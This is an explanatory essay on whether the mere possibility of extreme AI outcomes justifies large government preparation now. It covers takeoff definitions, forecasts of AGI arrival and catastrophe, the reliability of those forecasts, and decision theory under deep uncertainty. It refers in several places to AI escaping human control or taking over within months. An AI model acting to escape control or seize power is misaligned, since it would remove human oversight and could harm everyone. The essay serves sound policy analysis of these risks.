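# Possibility and Probability as Grounds for Preparing for Extreme AI Scenarios

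## What is the argument for preparing for AI scenarios that are only possible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day cause a catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, helping a small group seize a government, or escaping human control. Researchers, company heads and officials disagree about how likely any of this is, and about how soon and how suddenly it could happen. Some people think governments can act without settling that disagreement, because a disaster this bad would justify large preparations now even if it is only possible, not likely.

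The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the major AI companies expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) soon, and that although they may be wrong, we must at minimum take the possibility seriously. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly says that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

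In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing we know rules out a rapid scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe.
2. The harm would be vast, or irreversible, or both.
3. Preparation has to come before the event.
4. The effort is not wasted if events go slowly instead.
5. So large preparation is justified now.

Supporters often add that governments already plan this way for nuclear terrorism. The Belfer Center's *The Armageddon Test* reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer acknowledged the threat to senators in 1946, saying, "Of course it could be done."

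The argument concludes that preparation should be large, but none of its four premises contains a number, so it depends on an unstated premise. That premise may be that a vast enough harm deserves large preparation however improbable it is, or that the probability isn't tiny. The two premises give different arguments, and it is often hard to tell which one a writer is making.

### Possible in what sense?

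People use "possible" in several senses and switch between them. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Walking to the Moon is logically possible, but being a married bachelor is not. An event is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and they don't allow anyone to walk to the Moon.

When someone says "we can't rule it out", they are usually talking about their own information. For example, the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9, but a person who has never looked it up can't rule out a 7. A 7 is possible only in the sense that the person's information doesn't exclude it.

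The argument for preparing for extreme AI scenarios requires only that they be bare possibilities, meaning that nothing we know rules them out. An outcome can be a bare possibility whether its chance is one in a billion or one in two. It may also no longer be possible in this sense after we learn more. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question.

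The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use that asteroid as an example of a "speculative" risk, meaning one that research might still show to be zero. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. They also count catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) as speculative. They don't count nuclear war, because more observation would do little to remove the uncertainty about how events will unfold.

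The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that this distinction is incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put each risk, nuclear or AI, at 0% or 100%. The paper grants that the AI case is harder, but treats the difference as one of degree.

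### Where probabilities come from

A car insurer can estimate the probability of an accident from its frequency, using records of how many accidents drivers of a given age had last year. A poker player can calculate probabilities from a model of the deck. Four of the 52 cards are aces, so the chance of drawing one from a full deck is about 7.7%. When there are neither records nor a precise model, the only option is subjective probability, a number that expresses a person's degree of belief.

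Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that forecasters of AI catastrophe have only personal judgment to rely on, which is why their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, do vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who also said that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess." The estimates may differ partly because some people mean human extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

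A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rejects the claim that these estimates have no basis. Although the event as a whole has no precedent, its parts do. People have built increasingly capable machines, designers have failed to make systems do what they wanted, and species have died out after a stronger one displaced them. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply. To use invented figures, if there is a 50% chance that someone builds very capable AI, a 20% chance that it is then misaligned and a 10% chance that this ends in extinction, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, or the result will be wrong. Forecasters still have to judge how closely the precedents resemble the AI case, so the method adds structure to personal judgment more than it replaces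 it.

Planners call uncertainty "deep" when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, on how events cause one another, or on the full list of possible outcomes. Roulette is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone agrees on the possible outcomes and their odds. With AI, experts dispute all of these things. Planners often respond by writing scenarios, which describe futures that a plan should be able to cope with and don't need probabilities. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for decisions under deep uncertainty, including some in which AI's abilities level off. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updates an earlier set that officials have used widely across government.

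### Takeoff and timelines

"Rapid" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either timelines or takeoff. Timelines are about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or, if misaligned, by taking control. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years or longer.

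Human-level AI can arrive early without a fast takeoff, or late with one. AI might reach human level next year and then take two decades to get far beyond it, or it might reach human level in 2060 and get far beyond it within a month. A rapid scenario can involve an early arrival, a fast takeoff or both. A planner needs to know which, because an early arrival leaves less time before the trouble starts, while a fast takeoff leaves less time to react once it has.

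Writers also draw the line between fast and slow in different places. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for a takeoff lasting minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a "slow" takeoff by this test could be the fastest economic change in history.

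Christiano's test measures takeoff by changes in economic output, while other definitions use changes in the AI itself. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines takeoff speed as the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, regardless of what people see happening around them. If an AI became vastly more capable over a weekend inside one company's data centre while the economy carried on as before, that would be a fast takeoff by the 2017 definition, but Christiano's test would not register it until output changed.

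The usual proposed route to a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI's abilities grow rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. Each better system speeds up the work on the next. Whether the process accelerates or fizzles depends on how fast AI's research ability grows compared with how fast the remaining problems get harder. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' obligation under international law to regulate AI, allows that returns might diminish until progress stops. It still treats an intelligence explosion as something nobody can prudently rule out, which is almost exactly the argument's opening premise.

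### What counts as preparation

"Preparation" covers measures with very different costs, and different people bear them.

| Kind of preparation | Examples | Who bears the cost | Cost if the scenario never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | Studies of how AI fails, tests of new models, incident reports | Mostly taxpayers, with some paperwork for developers | Low; much of the knowledge stays useful |
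| Emergency response capability | Trained staff, exercises, backup power and communications | Taxpayers and operators of essential services | Moderate, and it recurs every year |
| Prevention | Work on making AI safe, protection of models against theft, defences against engineered diseases | Taxpayers and developers | Moderate to high; some defences serve other purposes |
| Restrictions on developers and users | Licences, limits on computing power, bans on publishing models, a pause in development | Developers, and everyone who would have used the AI | Possibly very high, in lost benefits and lost freedom |

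The categories overlap. A duty to report incidents, for example, is a form of monitoring, but it binds companies by law. The last row is still different in kind, because it limits what people may do even if they think the danger is imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this difference in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to count a violation of that principle in a cost-benefit analysis. They object much less to funding research. The AI Futures Project doubts that they apply the principle consistently, and asks whether measures against discrimination by AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor also care about, would pass the same test.

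Restrictions can also increase other dangers. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI makes them easier for governments to watch, which helps against a runaway superintelligence. But it concentrates the market and makes many applications depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all.

### The home insurance comparison

People routinely prepare for unlikely events, and home insurance is the standard example. Suppose a house would cost $300,000 to rebuild and fire destroys one in 3,000 such houses each year. The expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, is $100 a year. Many owners will happily pay $150 a year for insurance, knowing they will probably never claim. They pay more than the expected loss because a fire would ruin them.

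So an owner can sensibly buy insurance without thinking a fire is likely. But the insurer bases the price on how often fires happen. At $15,000 a year, hardly anyone would buy the policy, even though a fire would be just as possible. The possibility of a fire gives the owner a reason to consider insurance, and its probability helps the owner decide how much is worth buying.

The insurance comparison also fits some kinds of preparation better than others. Insurance pays out after a loss, but no payment could make up for human extinction, so preventing it is more like installing a smoke alarm or better wiring. Owners also buy insurance with their own money, while a government that restricts AI imposes a burden on people who might not have agreed to it. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also use the comparison in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but they think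 an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, so their case doesn't rest on mere possibility.

### Which steps people dispute

All of the argument's premises can be disputed to some degree. The opening claim, that nothing rules out a rapid catastrophe, is the hardest to deny as worded. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists eight kinds of reason for doubting that decisive AI capability will emerge quickly and five for expecting it. The reasons for doubt include that general intelligence may need breakthroughs beyond current methods, that physical and network limits would stop an AI from spreading rapidly, and that self-improvement would become increasingly difficult. Most of these reasons, if sound, make a rapid scenario less likely without excluding it. To reject the claim outright, a critic has to show that some barrier makes a rapid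 catastrophe impossible.

Few people deny that a catastrophe would be terrible, but they disagree about how to measure the harm. If we count every life that might ever exist, extinction becomes almost infinitely bad and outweighs every other consideration. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for prevention doesn't require counting this way. They base it on ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Their argument therefore depends less on the premise that the harm would be vast, but it needs an estimate of how probable a catastrophe is, and knowing only that one is possible doesn't provide that.

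It seems obvious that people would need to prepare in advance for an AI takeoff that lasts days. One objection is that smaller accidents will happen first and people can respond then. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that such warnings are unlikely to be clear, and that even clear ones would help far more if preparation had already begun.

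Another problem, raised by Narayanan and Kapoor, is that people may not yet know enough to prepare well. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work, they think laws passed now against the harms of AGI would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. If they are right, the claim that preparation is never wasted is also doubtful, because a law that solves the wrong problem may be useless whether AI develops slowly or quickly.

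The AI Futures Project points to the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. It objects that people who reason this way treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety. The objection is fair, but a government can accept it and still not know whether to spend a million dollars or a hundred billion, or whether to restrict anyone at all. The group asks governments to use expert judgment, a weighing of risks and benefits, and common sense, rather than to act on possibility alone. The first two involve estimating likelihood.

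## How likely are rapid AI scenarios, and can the estimates be trusted?

Rapid AI scenarios, often described as low-probability and high-impact, involve three separate probabilities: that transformative AI arrives soon, that takeoff is fast, and that the result is a catastrophe. Someone can think transformative AI is likely to arrive soon but catastrophe is unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can take over AI research in 2027 a little under 50%, and thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future that year. He also notes that people use "timelines" to refer to different events, from the first system with some ability to the point where human decisions stop mattering, or even the death of everyone.

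### Arrival

The AI Futures Project has some of the shortest published timelines. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, rather than go without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Everyone on the team thinks the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

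A report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

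METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which was above the exponential trend. METR uses software tasks, so a long horizon is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

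The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In April and May it asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

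Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do one job inside one company, while the panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good at every desk job. The panel also answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI, so the two groups do disagree.

The same people can give forecasts decades apart depending on how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the first date had been 2060.

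The early arrival of AGI can no longer fairly be called "low probability." Even the panel's experts give about a one in five chance of AGI within thirteen years, which is a short time to build institutions. The term might still fit AGI in the next year or two, if the panel is right.

### Takeoff

A fast takeoff is harder to quantify. The AI Futures Project tried in 2025 with its *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to its scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast estimates how long people working without AI would need to get from one milestone to the next, and how many times faster AI would do the research. The last step runs from an AI vastly better than the best human researcher to one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The central estimate is that people would need 95 years for this step and AI would work 250 times faster, so it would take about four and a half months.

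The 95-year figure is very uncertain. The forecasters' 80% confidence interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and dividing by the same 250 gives anything from about four days to 4,000 years. So the calculation shows how a takeoff could take months, but it rules out very little.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have read too much into METR's report on this point. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may become good at AI research. They doubt that it would then quickly master everything else, because that might require data that is slow to collect in some fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains a good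 deal of Anthropic's speed-up.

Others are more alarmed. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6–12 months. Informed people disagree so widely that it is equally a guess to call a fast takeoff probable or improbable.

### Catastrophe

Most organised forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe are low in the everyday sense. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate answers for slow and rapid progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.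 "Rapid" here refers to how early AI reaches that level, not to a takeoff.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question, because the best models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on its benchmark. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the project.

The best-known earlier figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Rose Hadshar reports that 169 forecasters, some superforecasters and some experts in relevant fields, worked through four stages of forecasting and deliberation. The AI question in the table is about human extinction, a much worse outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity.

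| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, median expert, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, if progress is slow | Same | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, if progress is rapid | Same | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median, September 2026 | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
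| 2022 tournament, median AI expert | Human extinction | – | – | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, median superforecaster | Human extinction | – | – | 0.38% |

The panel expects a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 to be about five times more likely if progress is rapid, and one by 2030 to be about twelve times more likely. Forecasters explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some doubted that any disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because smaller ones would come first and lead to protective laws. On the median figures, even an expert who was certain of rapid progress would see a 10% chance of catastrophe this century. Disagreement about whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2050 therefore can't explain estimates far above that, which depend on what people think very capable AI would do.

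The panel's experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe can fairly be called "low", but 2% by 2050 is much more than a bare possibility. It is more than twice the chance that a house with a one in 3,000 annual risk of fire burns down over the same period.

Some published estimates are much higher because they use a lower threshold for "catastrophe". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) covers an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. A million deaths is far fewer than 10% of the world's population, which is about 800 million people. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel sees a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050,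 in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

Individual leaders often give estimates well above the panel's. Axios reports about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It describes Amodei's figure as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute, introducing its AI forecasts, gives his 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. A reader who sees only one description could easily misunderstand what he fears.

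### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use any of these estimates of existential risk. They say that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a well-founded theory, or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these exists for AI catastrophe.

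A reference class is a set of similar past cases, such as a car insurer's records. Choosing a different set of past drivers might change the insurer's estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from any of these whether superintelligence can be built or controlled. They accept that every event is unique to some degree, but they consider human extinction from AI much more unusual than the collapse of the Soviet Union.

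A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. AI has no equivalent relationship. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by estimating when computers will match the human brain's computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and the method doesn't address loss of control.

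That leaves track records, about which they make a mathematical argument. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million chance ten thousandfold. How many forecasts would it take to show with 95% confidence that F is better?

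The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1% and, as is most likely, doesn't happen. F's forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier penalty of 0.000001, and G's forecast of 1% gets 0.0001. G's penalty is tiny even though G overstated the risk tenfold.

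If G's floor is ε (here 0.01), F and G differ only on a share ε of events. On those events, F's average lead is of order ε under logarithmic scoring and ε² under Brier, so across all events it is of order ε² and ε³. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). Distinguishing F's lead from luck therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under logarithmic scoring and 1/ε⁶ under Brier, or a hundred million and a trillion when ε is 0.01.

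Narayanan and Kapoor go a bit too far in concluding that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks. Their forecasters F and G forecast different events, so most of the millions of forecasts are needed to average out luck. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99% of them and the luck cancels out. The same kind of calculation then gives roughly a hundred thousand questions under either scoring rule, or about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. A determined organisation could collect that many. It would learn who exaggerates the chances of rare events in general, but would still have to assume that the habit carries over to AI.

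They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may also raise the estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster is safer choosing a number near the top of their range.

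Their main evidence is the 2022 tournament. The middle half of AI experts gave estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters were at 1% or below. Few people changed their minds, despite months of discussion and cash rewards for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up, in which 22 people worked together to find what divided them. It produced no more agreement than the tournament. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

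### Replies

Forecasters have replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is making one, but readers may take the word to mean one in fifty or one in a million. Numbers also let people see when opinion shifts. War in Europe, like rapid AI scenarios, had no clear reference class, but in mid-December 2021, while commentators still disagreed, Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 a 34% chance. Their estimate was 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

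The example is a good argument that unique events can have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny this. They object that forecasts about AI lack evidence. In the 2021 example, troops were gathering on a border, and everyone found out within weeks who was right. Others have tried to supply the missing evidence. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects possible reference classes for a catastrophe from superhuman AI, but grants that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

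A better reply, I think many readers would agree, came from a reader of their essay, who pointed out that uncertainty cuts both ways.

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restricting AI is unnecessary, or of Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restrictions would increase existential risk. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the danger, but set this possibility aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. That argument is about whether restrictions are legitimate, and it doesn't make the low estimates more accurate.

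Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. This spring, the institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. METR measured three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

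*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. It finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that anyone who trusts the tournament should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts. It doesn't prove that 0.38% was too low, because a forecaster can misjudge how capable AI becomes and still be right about whether it kills everyone. But the 2026 panel thinks rapid progress makes catastrophe several times more likely, so people who underestimated the progress probably underestimated the risk somewhat too.

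The AI Futures Project has predicted AI progress both too early and too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had already put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous models did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one forecaster's date for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update followed. It is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but a government that had built a ten-year plan around any one of these dates would have had to redo it within months. These swings are one reason to plan for a broad range of arrival dates, as the philosopher Toby Ord recommends.

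A good record of forecasting AI's abilities may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. Nardo observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that the best-known early forecasts held up on technical matters but mostly failed on politics and culture, which will increasingly decide how AI turns out. AI systems that make forecasts have a similar gap in their record. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much their performance drops on other kinds.

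Sarma and colleagues take a middle position in the RAND report. They call forecasting methods immature, and note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and use the same data often reach very different conclusions. But they think trends in computing power and investment are informative. They suggest revisiting any plan that assumes long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change that probability. Language models drafted most of the report, and the human authors then checked and revised the drafts.

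The main advice from Sarma and colleagues is to use forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and governments could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Sarma and colleagues would choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. But someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible. An official who plans for early AGI but not for an alien invasion has judged early AGI to be more likely, even without assigning it a probability.

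## Can bare possibility justify preparing?

The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks planners rely too heavily on probability. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, which accompanied his book *Worst Cases* (2005), he argues that people have come to see probability as the only rational way to reason. He wants to balance it with "possibilistic thinking", which focuses on how bad an outcome would be. Airline passengers use both kinds of thinking. They fly because they know crashes are extremely rare, but they also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and Clarke thinks it is reasonable to worry about that.

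*Possibilistic thinking* argues that large disasters don't give us a meaningful distribution of past events to calculate from, which is a good reason for wanting something besides probability. A car insurer's method of calculating from past events therefore tends to fail where the losses are greatest.

But Clarke still takes likelihood into account. He grants that worst cases probably won't happen, and his paper offers possibilistic thinking as a complement to probability. His best examples are also more than bare possibilities. *Worst Cases* described the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina hit, but Clarke says that experts had predicted the flood and that engineers knew how to prevent it. He expected a flu pandemic because there had already been several. He also mentions life insurance, which pays out on an event that is unlikely today but certain eventually. These examples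 are good reasons not to ignore a terrible outcome just because it is unlikely, but they don't help a planner who has no idea how likely the outcome is.

### Catastrophes on both sides

The main objection to planning from bare possibility is that the preparations might cause a catastrophe too. For any disaster that could happen if a government does nothing, someone can name one that could happen if it acts. If the mere possibility of a disaster were enough to require avoiding it, the government would have to both act and not act.

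The security expert Bruce Schneier makes this objection in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). A nuclear plant could melt down, but a country without one could run short of power and fall into anarchy. Planes that fly near volcanic ash could crash, but if airlines ground them, transplant organs will arrive too late and patients will die. Schneier also complains that worst-case thinkers look at only half of the costs and benefits, treat an imagined disaster as if it were certain, and then expect their opponents to prove it impossible. Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine" on nuclear terrorism is a well-known example of treating a possible disaster as certain.

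Schneier would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the status quo. This rule is hard to apply to AI because both a pause in development and the arrival of superintelligence would change the status quo.

With AI, the rival possibility is usually that if careful companies pause, a less careful one, perhaps in another country, could overtake them and lose control of what it builds. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) asks whether Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Nothing we know rules out a catastrophic loss of the lead or a catastrophic fast takeoff, but these bare possibilities favour opposite policies.

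### Hansson's two tests

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to work out when arguments like these should count. His *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) is about nanotechnology. Opponents wanted to stop it because tiny machines might control people's behaviour or replace the human race, while supporters wanted to develop it because it might cure major diseases. Hansson calls both "mere possibility arguments." The negative kind has the form "A can lead to B, B should not happen, so A should not happen."

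Some of these arguments are sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a pistol that has just come off the line, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe it is, but he should still put it down. He gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger, and nobody can think of a comparable disaster that might follow if he doesn't.

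Hansson contrasts the pistol with the argument that research on nanodevices for carrying drugs around the body should stop because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument is much weaker, because the same devices might cure diseases better than existing treatments.

People can also invent any number of mere possibility arguments. Almost anything we do could start a social conflict that ends in war. Since this applies to every option, a planner can usually ignore it. Hansson proposes two tests to separate such possibilities from those that matter to a particular decision.

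In the test of alternative effects, the planner looks for a good outcome that A might just as plausibly lead to and that matters at least as much as avoiding B. For example, insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. In the test of alternative causes, the planner looks for a similar harm that is just as plausible without A. Critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without nanotechnology, but any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever researchers would work on instead.

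If an argument fails a test, the opposite conclusion doesn't follow. Hansson says that when the good and bad outcomes are equally important, the planner has only lost a reason to avoid A. He also counts two outcomes as equally plausible when nobody can tell which is more plausible.

Supporters of a pause argue that developing AI at full speed might lead to a fast takeoff in which people lose control. But AI might also cure diseases and make people much richer. Supporters can reply that the cures could come later, whereas nobody recovers from extinction, so their argument has a fair chance of passing the test of alternative effects. It does worse on the test of alternative causes, because if careful companies pause, a careless one might bring about the same takeoff. If we can't say that this is any less plausible than a takeoff caused by full-speed development, the bare possibility of a fast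 takeoff is no reason to pause.

The argument against pausing has the same weakness. A careless developer might get hold of powerful AI even if the careful companies carry on, for example by stealing their models. The race might also make the careful companies careless. To get any further, both sides have to estimate how likely these outcomes are, which depends on how far behind the rivals are, whether they would join a pause, and how hard it is to steal a model.

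Cheaper preparations, such as studying the ways AI fails, are easier to justify. It is hard to imagine this research causing a catastrophe, though it might help companies build dangerous systems sooner. A planner could reasonably find that less plausible than the harm the research might prevent, and fund it. But the planner would then be comparing likelihoods, even without using numbers.

In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz calls symmetry arguments of this sort weak and preliminary, because they rely on only some of the possible effects of each option and more elaborate reasoning will replace them. This seems right, and it is also true of the arguments that fail Hansson's tests.

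### Etzioni, Bostrom and Pascal's wager

The same objection comes up in an older debate. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is worth acting as if the Christian God exists, because not doing so could mean everlasting hell. A common reply is that other gods are possible too, and might punish people who took Pascal's advice. Neil Manson makes a similar point about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before the science is settled. He argues that if the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to require a precaution, it would also be enough to forbid any precaution that might itself cause a catastrophe.

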